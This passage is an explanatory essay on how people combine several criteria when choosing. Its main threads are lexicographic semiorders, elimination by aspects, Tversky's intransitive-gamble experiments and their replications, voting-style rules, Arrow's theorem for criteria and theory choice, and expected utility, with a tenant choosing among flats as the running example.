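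This tells us how the employer compares two applicants, but not whom he hires from all three, since each of them loses to one of the others. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend the rule to larger menus by elimination. On each criterion in turn, the agent drops every remaining alternative that falls more than σ short of the best one remaining. If M0(S) = S, the survivors of round i are

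Mi(S) = {s in Mi−1(S) : fi(s) + σ ≥ fi(t) for every t in Mi−1(S)}.

The employer first drops x, who is 4 points below z, and then hires y for the extra experience.

Manzini and Mariotti show that Tversky's rule can reproduce *any* pattern of choices from pairs. The rule can do this even if each criterion only sorts alternatives into good, neutral and bad, and only a good alternative can eliminate a bad one. To reproduce a pattern, we add one criterion for each alternative, which marks that alternative good, everything it beats bad, and the rest neutral. In any pair, only the winner's criterion eliminates anything. Tversky had suspected that his rule was too restrictive for many situations, because an advantage on a later criterion can never make up for a large disadvantage on an earlier one. But an experimenter who shows people only pairs has to specify in advance which criteria those people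 use, because otherwise any choices would fit the rule.

The model does restrict choices from larger menus. For a finite set of alternatives, Manzini and Mariotti show that an agent's choices fit a lexicographic semiorder exactly when they satisfy *Reducibility*. This condition requires that for any collection of menus, there are some x and y, appearing together on at least one of them, such that removing y from a menu that contains x never changes the choice, provided the shorter menu is also in the collection. The idea is that x eliminates y on the first criterion that has any effect. On that criterion, x also eliminates anything y would have eliminated, so y makes no difference. Contraction consistency is stricter because it requires that removing *any* rejected alternative makes no difference.

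Thresholds allow exactly the same choices as sequences of arbitrary rationales without cycles when there are finitely many alternatives, but fewer when there are infinitely many. Suppose an agent chooses from finite menus of positive whole numbers. She drops each number whose immediate predecessor is on the menu, then takes the largest one left. She takes 6 from 4 and 6, but 4 from 4, 5 and 6. If she used thresholds, her first effective criterion would have to let some number eliminate its successor, say 4 eliminate 5. Since 5 is gone after this round, 5 must eliminate 6 in the same round. But then 4 outscores 6 by more than the threshold and eliminates it even when 5 is absent, which contradicts her choice of 6 from 4 and 6. This problem doesn't arise with a finite list, because the first criterion can let the second-to-last number eliminate the last, which has no successor.

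### Elimination in a random order

Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) drops the fixed order. Each alternative has a set of *aspects*, such as being cheap or having a balcony, and each aspect α has a weight u(α). The agent picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, from those that some but not all of the remaining alternatives have. She eliminates every alternative without it, and repeats both steps until one alternative is left.

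The probability that she chooses x from menu S is therefore

P(x, S) = Σ u(α) P(x, Sα) / Σ u(β).

The denominator sums over every aspect β that some but not all members of S have, and the numerator sums over those that x has. Sα is the set of alternatives in S with aspect α, and P(x, {x}) = 1. The formula is recursive because it uses the probabilities for smaller menus to calculate those for larger ones.

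Suppose a tenant can choose between a cheap flat and a large flat with a balcony. She gives a weight of 5 to cheap, 4 to large and 1 to a balcony, so she takes each flat with probability 5/10. Then a large flat with a garden comes on the market, and she gives a garden a weight of 1 too.

- The cheap flat wins if she draws "cheap", with probability 5/11, or about 45%.
- The balcony flat wins if she draws "balcony", with probability 1/11. If she draws "large", with probability 4/11, both large flats survive and each then wins half the time. In total, the balcony flat wins with probability 1/11 + 4/11 × 1/2 = 3/11, or about 27%.
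- The garden flat also wins with probability 3/11.

The new flat has drawn far more choices away from the similar flat than from the different one, which is called the *similarity effect*. In a simpler model, each alternative has one fixed weight, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that weight. Since each flat is chosen half the time against either of the others, that model would give each a third of the choices when all three are available.

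Elimination by aspects cannot explain every effect of a longer menu. Under this rule, adding an alternative never makes another one more likely to win, but in the camera experiment, adding C made B more popular. The rule also produces no cycles, if an agent is said to prefer whichever of two alternatives she chooses more than half the time. Aspects that both alternatives share don't affect the choice between them, so x wins more than half the time exactly when its aspects have the greater total weight. Preferences therefore follow the ranking of all the alternatives by total weight, which cannot contain a cycle.

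### Tversky's gambles

By contrast, rules with a fixed order explain something new only when preferences contain cycles. Preferences without cycles are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

Manzini and Mariotti consider cycles common. They cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in which 64% of subjects had at least one cycle among just three alternatives. They also cite a study by Waite (2001), in which all the gray jays preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. None preferred one raisin at 28 cm to three at 56 cm.

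The best-known evidence comes from Tversky's 1969 paper, which used five gambles:

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. He expected them to notice the difference between a and e, and to choose the one with the better chance of winning.

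He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session. Eight of them chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Only these eight took part in the main experiment, where they chose from each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for money in each session.

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again, so Tversky tested *weak stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that someone who takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also takes x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated the condition, five of them significantly at the 5% level. One student took a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. A test of the lexicographic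 semiorder rejected it for only one student.

In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One explained that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the student said he did not think so but was not sure.

A second experiment, on choosing college applicants, gave similar results. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

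However, people can make intransitive choices without eliminating alternatives. Tversky's *additive difference model* allows such choices, although it is compensatory. The agent compares two alternatives on each criterion, converts each difference into points, and adds them up. Suppose each step up in prize is worth 2 points, but an advantage in probability is worth the square of the number of steps. Between neighbouring gambles, the agent prefers the larger prize, by 2 points to 1. Between a and e, it prefers the better chance, by 16 points to 8, so its choices form a cycle even though it considers both criteria every time. Tversky proves that with three or more criteria, the model guarantees transitivity only if the points on every criterion are proportional to the differences in subjective value.

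### How common are cycles?

Tversky chose his eight students because they had already shown the pattern. He argued that this does not matter to whether a given person is reliably intransitive, and the main sessions did use fresh choices. But because of this selection, six out of eight is weak evidence of how many people choose in cycles.

He also gave 36 unselected students a single session, and 13 of them met the criterion from the preliminary session. That number fell to six when he doubled the gaps in probability and to eight when he narrowed the gaps between prizes. Cycles therefore depend on how far apart the gambles are in probability and prize.

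Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, list several early replications with similar rates of intransitivity. Montgomery (1977) found that 7 of 21 people were intransitive, and Budescu and Weiss (1987) found 8 of 22. Lindman and Lyons (1978) used a different analysis and judged 22 of 42 people more likely to be intransitive than to be following either probability or prize.

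One objection is that weak stochastic transitivity can fail even when a person's preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose her mood changes from day to day, and she is equally likely to have any of the rankings a, c, e; c, e, a; and e, a, c. She then chooses a over c, c over e, and e over a two-thirds of the time each, so the proportions form a cycle even though each of her rankings is transitive.

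A better test for such a person is the *triangle inequality*:

P(a over c) + P(c over e) + P(e over a) ≤ 2.

Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so a mixture of rankings cannot average more than two. Birnbaum and Gutierrez report that a 2006 analysis by Regenwetter and others found that Tversky's data satisfied this condition. Some of the sums in his raw data exceed two, and the largest, for two of the students, is 2.35. This could be chance, since it is the largest of 80 such sums, each based on only 60 choices.

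In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data along with data from more than 20 other studies. They argue that a claim of intransitivity needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

This is a demanding standard, and the triangle inequality can also miss real cycles. If someone follows one cycle on half of all occasions and the opposite cycle on the other half, each proportion is one-half and the sum is only 1.5, even though she is never transitive. Researchers also disagree about the statistics. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data in 1985 and found no need to reject transitivity, but in 2006 Iverson and two other colleagues used a Bayesian method and concluded that the data did violate weak stochastic transitivity.

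Birnbaum and Gutierrez avoid some of these problems by looking at each person's whole pattern of choices and repeating each pair to measure errors. A person who has a fixed preference but makes a mistake with probability *e* will give different answers with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*) when asked the same question twice. If 32% of people reverse their choice, for example, the error rate is 20%. They can then estimate how many people have a truly intransitive pattern and how many only made a mistake.

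They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 unselected students, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. In both groups, the majority took the gamble with the better chance of winning in every pair, even when the two gambles were neighbours. Among gambles a, c and e, five students in the first group and one in the second repeated the cycle Tversky predicted. After allowing for errors, the estimated share with a true cycle in either direction was about 5% in the first group and 1% in the second. Even by Tversky's looser criterion, fewer than 10% were intransitive, compared with 36% of his unselected students.

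The display of the probabilities might explain part of the gap. Tversky's students saw discs, while these students saw percentages. Someone who cannot see the difference between 7/24 and 8/24 of a disc may treat the chances as equal and choose the gamble with the larger prize. She can then choose in a cycle even if she evaluates each gamble as a whole. In a second experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez used pie charts, with or without numbers. Cycles were slightly more common without the numbers, but still rare.

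These results make it unlikely that most people choose between such gambles in cycles, though some may. It is still unclear why the early replications found so many more people who did.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested whether people eliminate gambles by one criterion at a time, using two pairs:

| Pair | Risky gamble | Safe gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |
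| Second | 95% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25 | 95% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25 |

The two gambles in each pair have the same probabilities, so someone who compares one criterion at a time ignores the probabilities. Both pairs offer the same prizes, so she must take the risky gamble both times or the safe gamble both times. Someone who multiplies prizes by probabilities will tend to take the safe gamble in the first pair and the risky one in the second. Even most of the few people who seemed intransitive showed this kind of interaction between prizes and probabilities. Birnbaum (2010) reports four more studies in which few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

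Other researchers explain intransitive choices with a compensatory model. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor describe a simplified version of Tversky's additive difference model and fit it to data from six replications of his lottery task. The simplified model predicts cycles for some parameter values and none for others. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares compensatory and noncompensatory explanations. But Birnbaum and Gutierrez's pairs are also a problem for additive difference models. Those models also predict the same choice both times, because equal probabilities favor neither gamble.

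## What happens when the criteria vote or are weighed together?

The tenant can use all her criteria at once instead of eliminating flats by one criterion at a time. She can treat each criterion as a voter and hold an election among the flats, or she can score the flats on each criterion and add up the scores.

### Majority cycles

Flat C won by *majority rule*, under which one alternative beats another if it ranks higher on more criteria. The tenant's rankings by rent and size are opposites, so they cancel out in every pair and commute decides every comparison.

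Other rankings produce no winner. Suppose someone is choosing between three possible marriage partners, x, y and z.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

By majority rule, x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. Whoever she marries, someone else is better on two of the three criteria. If each criterion is equally likely to give any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, lead to a cycle like this one.

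In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked people in an experiment to choose between marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. He observed cycles in their preferences, which no utility function can represent, and argued from this that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately.

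In a more recent study, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. Overall, four models without cycles explained their choices better than four models that allow cycles. People might still decide by a majority of criteria, since most combinations of rankings produce no cycle. But cycles seem too rare in this setting to support May's broad conclusion.

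### Points, dominance and weights

Here are the three flats' points under the *Borda rule*, counting one for every flat ranked lower:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The tenant takes C. Totals can tie but they can't form a cycle, so the Borda rule always gives an answer. However, flats that she would never take can change that answer. Suppose two more come on the market:

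- E has a rent of 980, 35 square metres and a 50-minute commute.
- F has a rent of 1,000, 30 square metres and a 60-minute commute.

E and F are both worse than A on every criterion, but adding them makes A win with 9 points, against 8 each for B and C. Both rank between A and C on rent, which adds two points to A's lead over C on that criterion. They rank below both A and C on size and commute, so they add nothing to C's lead there. The tenant therefore chooses A from the five flats but C from the original three, which violates contraction consistency.

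One alternative *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto rule* keeps every alternative that no other dominates. It would discard E and F but keep A, B and C, so the tenant would still have to choose. The more lenient *q-Pareto rule* keeps every alternative that at most q others dominate. With q = 0 it is the ordinary Pareto rule. It keeps E only if q is at least 2, because A and B dominate E, and it keeps F only if q is at least 3, because A, B and E all dominate F.

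A *weighted sum* uses the actual rents, sizes and commutes. If s1, …, sn are an alternative's scores on the criteria and w1, …, wn are the weights, its total is

w1s1 + w2s2 + … + wnsn.

Suppose the tenant thinks a square metre is worth 4 a month in rent, and a minute of commuting costs her 2. Flat A's total is −900 + 4 × 40 − 2 × 30 = −800, B's is −840 and C's is −820, so she takes A. If a minute costs her 5 instead, A gets −890 and C gets −880, so she takes C. A and C tie when a minute costs her 4, and above that she prefers C to A.

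No positive weights would lead her to B, although no flat dominates it. B's rent and size are exactly halfway between those of A and C, but its commute is longer than either. Its total is therefore always below the average of A's and C's totals, so at least one of those flats scores higher. This means no weighted sum of these three numbers can reproduce the choice of the shortlisting tenant, who takes B. A sum could still favour B if the scores were not proportional to the measurements, for example if the first ten extra square metres mattered much more than the next ten.

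### Applying one rule to the output of another

Shvydun sets out 28 rules and studies how changes to the menu or the rankings affect their choices. Contraction consistency is easy to check for the rules above.

Of these rules, only the Borda rule fails the condition. A flat that beats every other by majority still beats those that remain when some leave the market. The Pareto and q-Pareto rules satisfy the condition when it is applied to each surviving flat separately, because removing flats cannot increase the number that dominate it. A weighted sum satisfies it as long as the weights and each flat's scores stay the same on every menu, since the totals then form a single ranking.

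Applying the Pareto rule before the Borda rule helps in our example, because it removes E and F and the Borda rule then chooses C again. But suppose E had 65 square metres and F had 70. No flat would then dominate any other, so the Pareto rule would remove nothing. A would win with 7 points, against 6 for C, so the two extra flats would still change the choice. Screening before a weighted sum makes no difference, because with positive weights a dominated flat always scores less than the one that dominates it.

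A *run-off* also combines two rules. If no alternative comes first on more than half the criteria, the run-off keeps the two with the most first places and chooses between them by majority. The eight rankings in Shvydun's example, where a and d tie for the most first places, show what can go wrong:

| Ranking | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 2 |
| a, c, d, b | 1 |
| b, c, a, d | 2 |
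| d, c, b, a | 1 |
| d, b, c, a | 2 |

Alternatives a and d reach the run-off, where a beats d by five criteria to three. But b and c would each have beaten a there by five to three. If we remove d, which was not chosen anyway, b has four first places and a has three, so they meet in the run-off and b wins. The run-off therefore violates contraction consistency, because when d is available, counting first places eliminates b before any majority vote between a and b.

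Two rules that each satisfy contraction consistency can violate it when combined. Shortlisting by rent and then by size is one example.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

In the 18th century, Borda and Condorcet began the search for a good way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no universal procedure exists, a result that *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology* (Tsoukiàs, 2003) describes as closing their discussion. Arrow was concerned with combining people's rankings, but *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) restates his theorem with criteria in place of people.

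A rule now takes one ranking from each criterion and returns an overall ranking. Ties are allowed in all of them. Arrow's four conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If x ranks above y on every criterion, x ranks above y overall.
- **Independence.** The overall order of x and y depends only on how each criterion orders x and y.
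- **Non-dictatorship.** No criterion is a *dictator*, meaning that whenever x ranks above y on it, x also ranks above y overall.

No rule satisfies all four conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of criteria. With only two alternatives, majority rule satisfies them all.

Economists often call both the third condition and contraction consistency "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the two are different. Contraction consistency applies when the menu changes and the rankings stay fixed, while Arrow's condition applies when the rankings change over a fixed set of alternatives. The Borda rule violates both. If the rents of the original E and F rise to 1,100 and 1,150, C overtakes A by 10 points to 9, even though nothing about A or C has changed.

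Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, proves a close relative of the theorem. He adds the assumption of *neutrality*, which says that a rule treats all pairs of alternatives alike. If the criteria order x and y in the same way as they order z and w, the overall result for both pairs must be the same. The proof finds a dictator:

1. Number the criteria from 1 to n. Suppose they all rank y above x, so y is above x overall. Now reverse them one at a time, in order. Once they all favour x, x must be above y. Let d be the first criterion whose reversal stops y from being strictly above x.
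2. If only the criteria before d favour x, then y is above x overall. If d favours x as well, then x is at least level with y.
3. Take any a and c such that d ranks a above c. Suppose a third alternative, b, is between them on criterion d, below both on every earlier criterion and above both on every later one.
4. The criteria that favour a over b are exactly those up to and including d, so a is at least level with b. Only the criteria before d favour c over b, so b is above c. Therefore a is above c.
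5. The order of a and c depends only on how the criteria rank those two, so a is above c wherever b is. Criterion d is a dictator.

Arrow's own theorem assumes an unrestricted domain rather than neutrality, so every combination of rankings the proof needs is available.

### Are the conditions reasonable within one agent?

Weak Pareto is hard to deny. If the tenant would reject a flat that is better on every criterion, she probably cares about something missing from her list.

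Non-dictatorship is easier to give up here than in politics, where a dictator overrides other people. Nobody is wronged if rent always overrides size. A tenant who ranks flats by rent and uses size only to break ties satisfies the other three conditions. The tenant may have to give up a lot of space to save very little rent, which is a good reason for most people not to use this rule but doesn't make it incoherent.

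An unrestricted domain makes sense if the agent wants a rule that works for any rankings she might ever have, but sometimes the criteria are linked. If larger flats always cost more, the rankings by rent and size are always opposite. Under majority rule, those two criteria cancel out and commute decides every pair. Restricting the rankings in this way prevents cycles on the tenant's three criteria, but it makes commute a dictator, which violates one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

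When the tenant has only rankings, independence discards the information that other flats give about the size of the gaps, although it seems natural that she should be able to compare A with C without looking at E. If twenty flats fall between A and C in rent, the difference between their rents is likely to be larger than if A and C were next to each other. The Borda rule uses this information, though badly when the extra flats are bunched together.

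The agent could also give up on a complete ranking, since she only needs a choice. Okasha considers this unpromising, because similar impossibility results arise once the choices must satisfy some fairly reasonable properties.

### Scores that can be compared

Okasha thinks the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is one that Sen developed in the 1970s. Rankings contain very little information, so Sen replaced them with numerical scores and asked which comparisons between scores are meaningful. He kept Arrow's other conditions, but independence now requires that the overall order of x and y depend only on their scores.

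| What is meaningful | Example | Does it avoid the impossibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each criterion | A is cheaper than C | No |
| Differences within each criterion | The rent gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C | No |
| Ratios within each criterion | C is 50% larger than A | Only if no score can be negative |
| Differences and levels across criteria | C's advantage in size is greater than its disadvantage in rent | Yes |

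More precise measurements are therefore not enough, because the tenant can know that C is 20 square metres larger than A and costs 120 more without knowing which difference matters more. To use a weighted sum, she needs an exchange rate between the criteria, and that rate depends on the units. With a weight of 5 per minute of commuting she takes C, but if she measured the commute in hours and kept the weight at 5, she would take A.

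Using ratios can avoid the need for an exchange rate between units. Suppose she divides each flat's size by the product of its rent and commute. C's result is about twice A's, and B comes last. Measuring the commute in hours instead of minutes would multiply every result by 60, so the order would not change. But this rule assumes that a 1% increase in size exactly makes up for a 1% increase in rent. She could just as well square the commute to give it more importance, since the scale allows both rules and gives no basis for choosing between them.

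She could derive an exchange rate from the trades she would accept. If she would pay at most 40 more a month to save ten minutes, each minute saved is worth 4 a month to her. This is useful if she already knows her trade-offs and wants to apply them consistently, but less useful if she turned to a rule because she did not know how to make the trade.

### A test case: choosing between scientific theories

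Scientists also use several criteria to choose between theories. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that no unique algorithm combines them, because two scientists can weight them differently without either being irrational. This implies that there are too many acceptable rules, but Okasha points out that if the criteria only rank the theories, Arrow's theorem suggests that there is no acceptable rule.

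His main example of an escape is *Bayesian* reasoning, which uses two criteria. A theory's *prior* is its probability before the evidence, and its *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The Bayesian multiplies them and prefers the theory with the higher product. Suppose theory S has a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.2, while theory T has 0.3 and 0.4. The Bayesian prefers T, because its product is 0.12 and S's is 0.10. If the priors were 0.6 and 0.2, the Bayesian would prefer S, with 0.12 to T's 0.08. In both cases S ranks first on prior and T ranks first on likelihood, so the result depends on the sizes of the probabilities, which rankings leave out.

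Stegenga's reply, also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that this escape is not compelling for theory choice. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that it is not always available. He had already doubted, for instance, that differences in fruitfulness can be measured. Where scores are comparable, many rules become acceptable again, so escaping Arrow's result brings back Kuhn's problem that no single rule is uniquely correct.

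Morreau argues that theory choice did not need rescuing. Better data can change which of two theories is more accurate, but not which is simpler. An unrestricted domain therefore requires rules to handle simplicity rankings that can never occur.

He illustrates this with a model in which a theory is a set of possible worlds. A theory's fit depends on how close its worlds are to those that the data allow, and its simplicity is that of its simplest world. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, including ties, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria contains over 2.2 billion pairs of rankings. The model has only 511 possible sets of data, so it produces at most 511 pairs.

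Okasha accepts that an unrestricted domain is inappropriate here, but he replies that Arrow's result also holds on many smaller domains. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, which covers the case of two criteria where the ranking by simplicity is fixed and there are no ties on either. In that case, some rules satisfy Arrow's remaining conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion always decides at least one pair.

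For example, suppose the order by simplicity is x, y, z. We can put x first whatever the data show, and then rank y and z by accuracy. Neither criterion is a dictator, because accuracy decides the order of y and z but cannot move x. The rule meets the conditions, but no scientist should use it, since x would stay first even if every experiment contradicted x.

Morreau also finds a limit to his own argument. The simplicity ranking of any three given theories is fixed, but another three can have a different ranking. He constructs twelve theories and 52 sets of data that together include every possible way two criteria can rank three alternatives. His version of the theorem then applies, so every neutral rule that satisfies weak Pareto has a dictator.

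The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a rule should be neutral. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics, but he expects similar cases within one field to be treated alike. The tenant's choice is closer to the cases within one field, since she has no reason to combine the same three rankings differently for different flats. A large market could easily contain all the patterns that the proof requires. If it does, a rule based on rankings alone would still fail, even with a fixed size for every flat.

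Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes something between rankings and measurements. A scientist gives each theory a grade on each criterion, using one scale for all of them. Around 1600, an astronomer might have graded Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories like this:

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
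| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Infinitely many rules satisfy Boyer-Kassem's eight basic conditions, which include transitivity and a requirement that adding or removing a third theory never changes the order of the other two. One such rule converts grades into points and adds them up, but the number of points for each grade is arbitrary. With 7 for very good, 5 for good, 3 for fair and 0 for bad, Ptolemy's theory wins by 13 to 12. If bad is worth 2 points instead, Copernicus's theory wins by 14 to 13.

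Boyer-Kassem prefers *Majority Judgment*, which compares the theories' median grades and needs no points. Both medians here are "good", so the rule compares the grades on either side of them. Ptolemy's are closer together, so his theory wins. If simplicity has twice the weight of each other criterion, Copernicus's theory wins. The astronomer still has to decide that "good" means the same for accuracy as for simplicity, and to choose the weights.

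## How do these rules differ from maximising expected utility?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which expected utility can describe an agent's preferences between lotteries. Their result is now usually stated with four conditions, called *axioms*. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
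- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. Both mixtures must give X and Z some chance.
- **Independence.** She prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above 0.

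An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a utility so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To find the utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The axioms imply that any other outcome is as good as some lottery between these two, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. If the walker is indifferent between carrying an umbrella and an even chance of staying dry without one or getting wet, carrying it has a utility of 0.5. Multiplying these utilities by ten gives the 0, 5 and 10 in the earlier example.

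Independence lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes. This gives a single lottery between those two outcomes, in which the probability of the best is Σ P × U. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

### Which rules break which axioms?

The tenant's rules compare flats, so we first have to decide how they apply to lotteries over flats. The simplest way is to use a lottery's expected score on each criterion. An even chance of A or B, for example, has an expected rent of 930 and an expected size of 45 square metres.

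| Rule | Completeness | Transitivity | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Lexicographic | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Majority | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks if criteria tie | Keeps |
| Shortlisting with a cut-off | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks at the cut-off | Breaks |

The weighted sum is a case of expected utility, with each flat's total as its utility.

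The lexicographic tenant compares flats by rent first and considers size only when the rents are equal. Suppose flats X and Y both cost 900, X is larger, and Z costs 910. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z. She also prefers Y to any lottery between X and Z, because even a small chance of Z raises the expected rent above 900.

Unlike expected utility maximisation, majority rule can produce cycles. It still satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion shrinks the gap between them on every criterion without changing which is ahead. Continuity fails if, for example, X beats Y on rent and ties with it on size and commute. If X is mixed with even a tiny chance of Z, which is worse than Y on size and commute, the mixture is worse than Y on those two criteria and loses to Y overall.

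The shortlisting tenant prefers A to C because C costs 120 more, which is over her cut-off of 100. Now suppose the landlord tosses a coin and gives her the flat she asked for if it lands heads, and B if it lands tails. Her expected rent is 930 if she asks for A and 990 if she asks for C. The difference is only 60, so she goes by size and asks for C, which violates independence. Continuity fails when one flat is exactly 100 cheaper than another, because a tiny chance of a more expensive flat can bring the gap below the cut-off.

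All four rules are complete, since they rank one option in every pair above the other or rank the two equally. The Pareto rule is incomplete because it can't compare A, B and C.

Some of these conclusions depend on how the rule treats lotteries. If the lexicographic tenant compared lotteries by their highest possible rent instead of their expected rent, she would violate independence too. Adding a chance of the same very expensive flat to two lotteries would make their highest rents equal, so she would then choose by size.

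### A ranking that no utility function fits

If nothing is uncertain, a utility function only has to give better alternatives higher numbers. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can do even this for a lexicographic ranking over a continuum.

Suppose rent and size can be any real numbers within some range, and the tenant compares rents first and sizes second. Suppose also that a function u represents her ranking.

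1. At any rent r, she prefers a flat of 60 square metres to one of 40, so u(r, 60) is greater than u(r, 40). Pick a fraction between these two numbers and call it q(r).
2. If rent s is lower than rent r, she prefers even the small flat at s to the large flat at r. Both numbers for s are therefore above both numbers for r, so q(s) and q(r) are different fractions.
3. Every possible rent therefore has its own fraction. But we can put all fractions in a list, and no list contains every real number in a range. There are too few fractions, so u cannot exist.

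Mandler and colleagues cite the general condition for a utility function to exist. There must be a set of alternatives, small enough to list, such that whenever x is better than y, some member of the set is no better than x and no worse than y. In the tenant's ranking, any flat ranked between a small flat and a large flat at rent r must also have rent r. The set would therefore need a flat for every possible rent, which is too many to list, so no utility function can represent the ranking.

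The problem disappears with finitely many alternatives, because the tenant can number them from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities. Utilities can also be assigned to an infinite list. We can give its members weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let each alternative's utility be the total weight of everything worse than it. Real rents come in whole cents, so Debreu's problem does not arise for actual tenants.

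### When a weighted sum is lexicographic

Suppose the tenant has three yes-or-no criteria, in order of importance: a rent under 1,000, a balcony and a lift. She could apply them lexicographically, or she could give them weights of 4, 2 and 1 and add up the weights of the criteria that each flat meets.

With three yes-or-no criteria, a lexicographic rule always agrees with a weighted sum that gives 4, 2 and 1 points to the criteria in order of importance. A flat that meets only the first criterion gets 4 points, and one that meets only the other two gets 3. The eight possible combinations get totals from 0 to 7, in lexicographic order. With more yes-or-no criteria, each weight is still twice the next. If each criterion is graded from 0 to 9, the weights can be powers of ten. The grades are then the digits of the total, and the first digit that differs decides which total is larger.

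A weighted sum normally lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but with these weights later criteria never make up for an earlier one. So an observer who sees the tenant choose only between flats whose features are certain can't tell which rule the tenant uses.

Under uncertainty, the lexicographic rule and a weighted sum can lead to different choices. Suppose flat X has an even chance of a low rent but no balcony or lift, while flat Y has both but definitely has a high rent. With weights of 4 for a low rent, 2 for a balcony and 1 for a lift, X has an expected total of 2 and Y has 3, so a tenant who maximises the expected total takes Y. A tenant who always puts the chance of a low rent first takes X. Even if we raised the weight on rent to 100, Y would still have the higher expected total if the chance of a low rent were only 2%. The same is true of any weight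 if the chance is small enough. The lexicographic tenant takes X however small the chance is, which again violates continuity.

### Why checklists maximise utility

The same method works for longer lists of properties. Mandler and colleagues describe a shopper at a used-car lot who asks for cars below his maximum price, then for manual transmissions, then sports cars, then Italian ones, and buys a red Alfa Romeo. At each step, he drops every car that lacks the property, unless all the remaining cars lack it, in which case he keeps them all.

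We can see why he maximises utility by writing each car as a row of ones and zeros, in checklist order, with a 1 for each property it has. Suppose he chooses x when y is also available and has a different row. Every step before the first difference treats the two cars alike, so y survives as long as x does. If y had the 1 there, he would drop x, so x must have it. He therefore always takes the car whose row ranks highest in lexicographic order, with 1 above 0.

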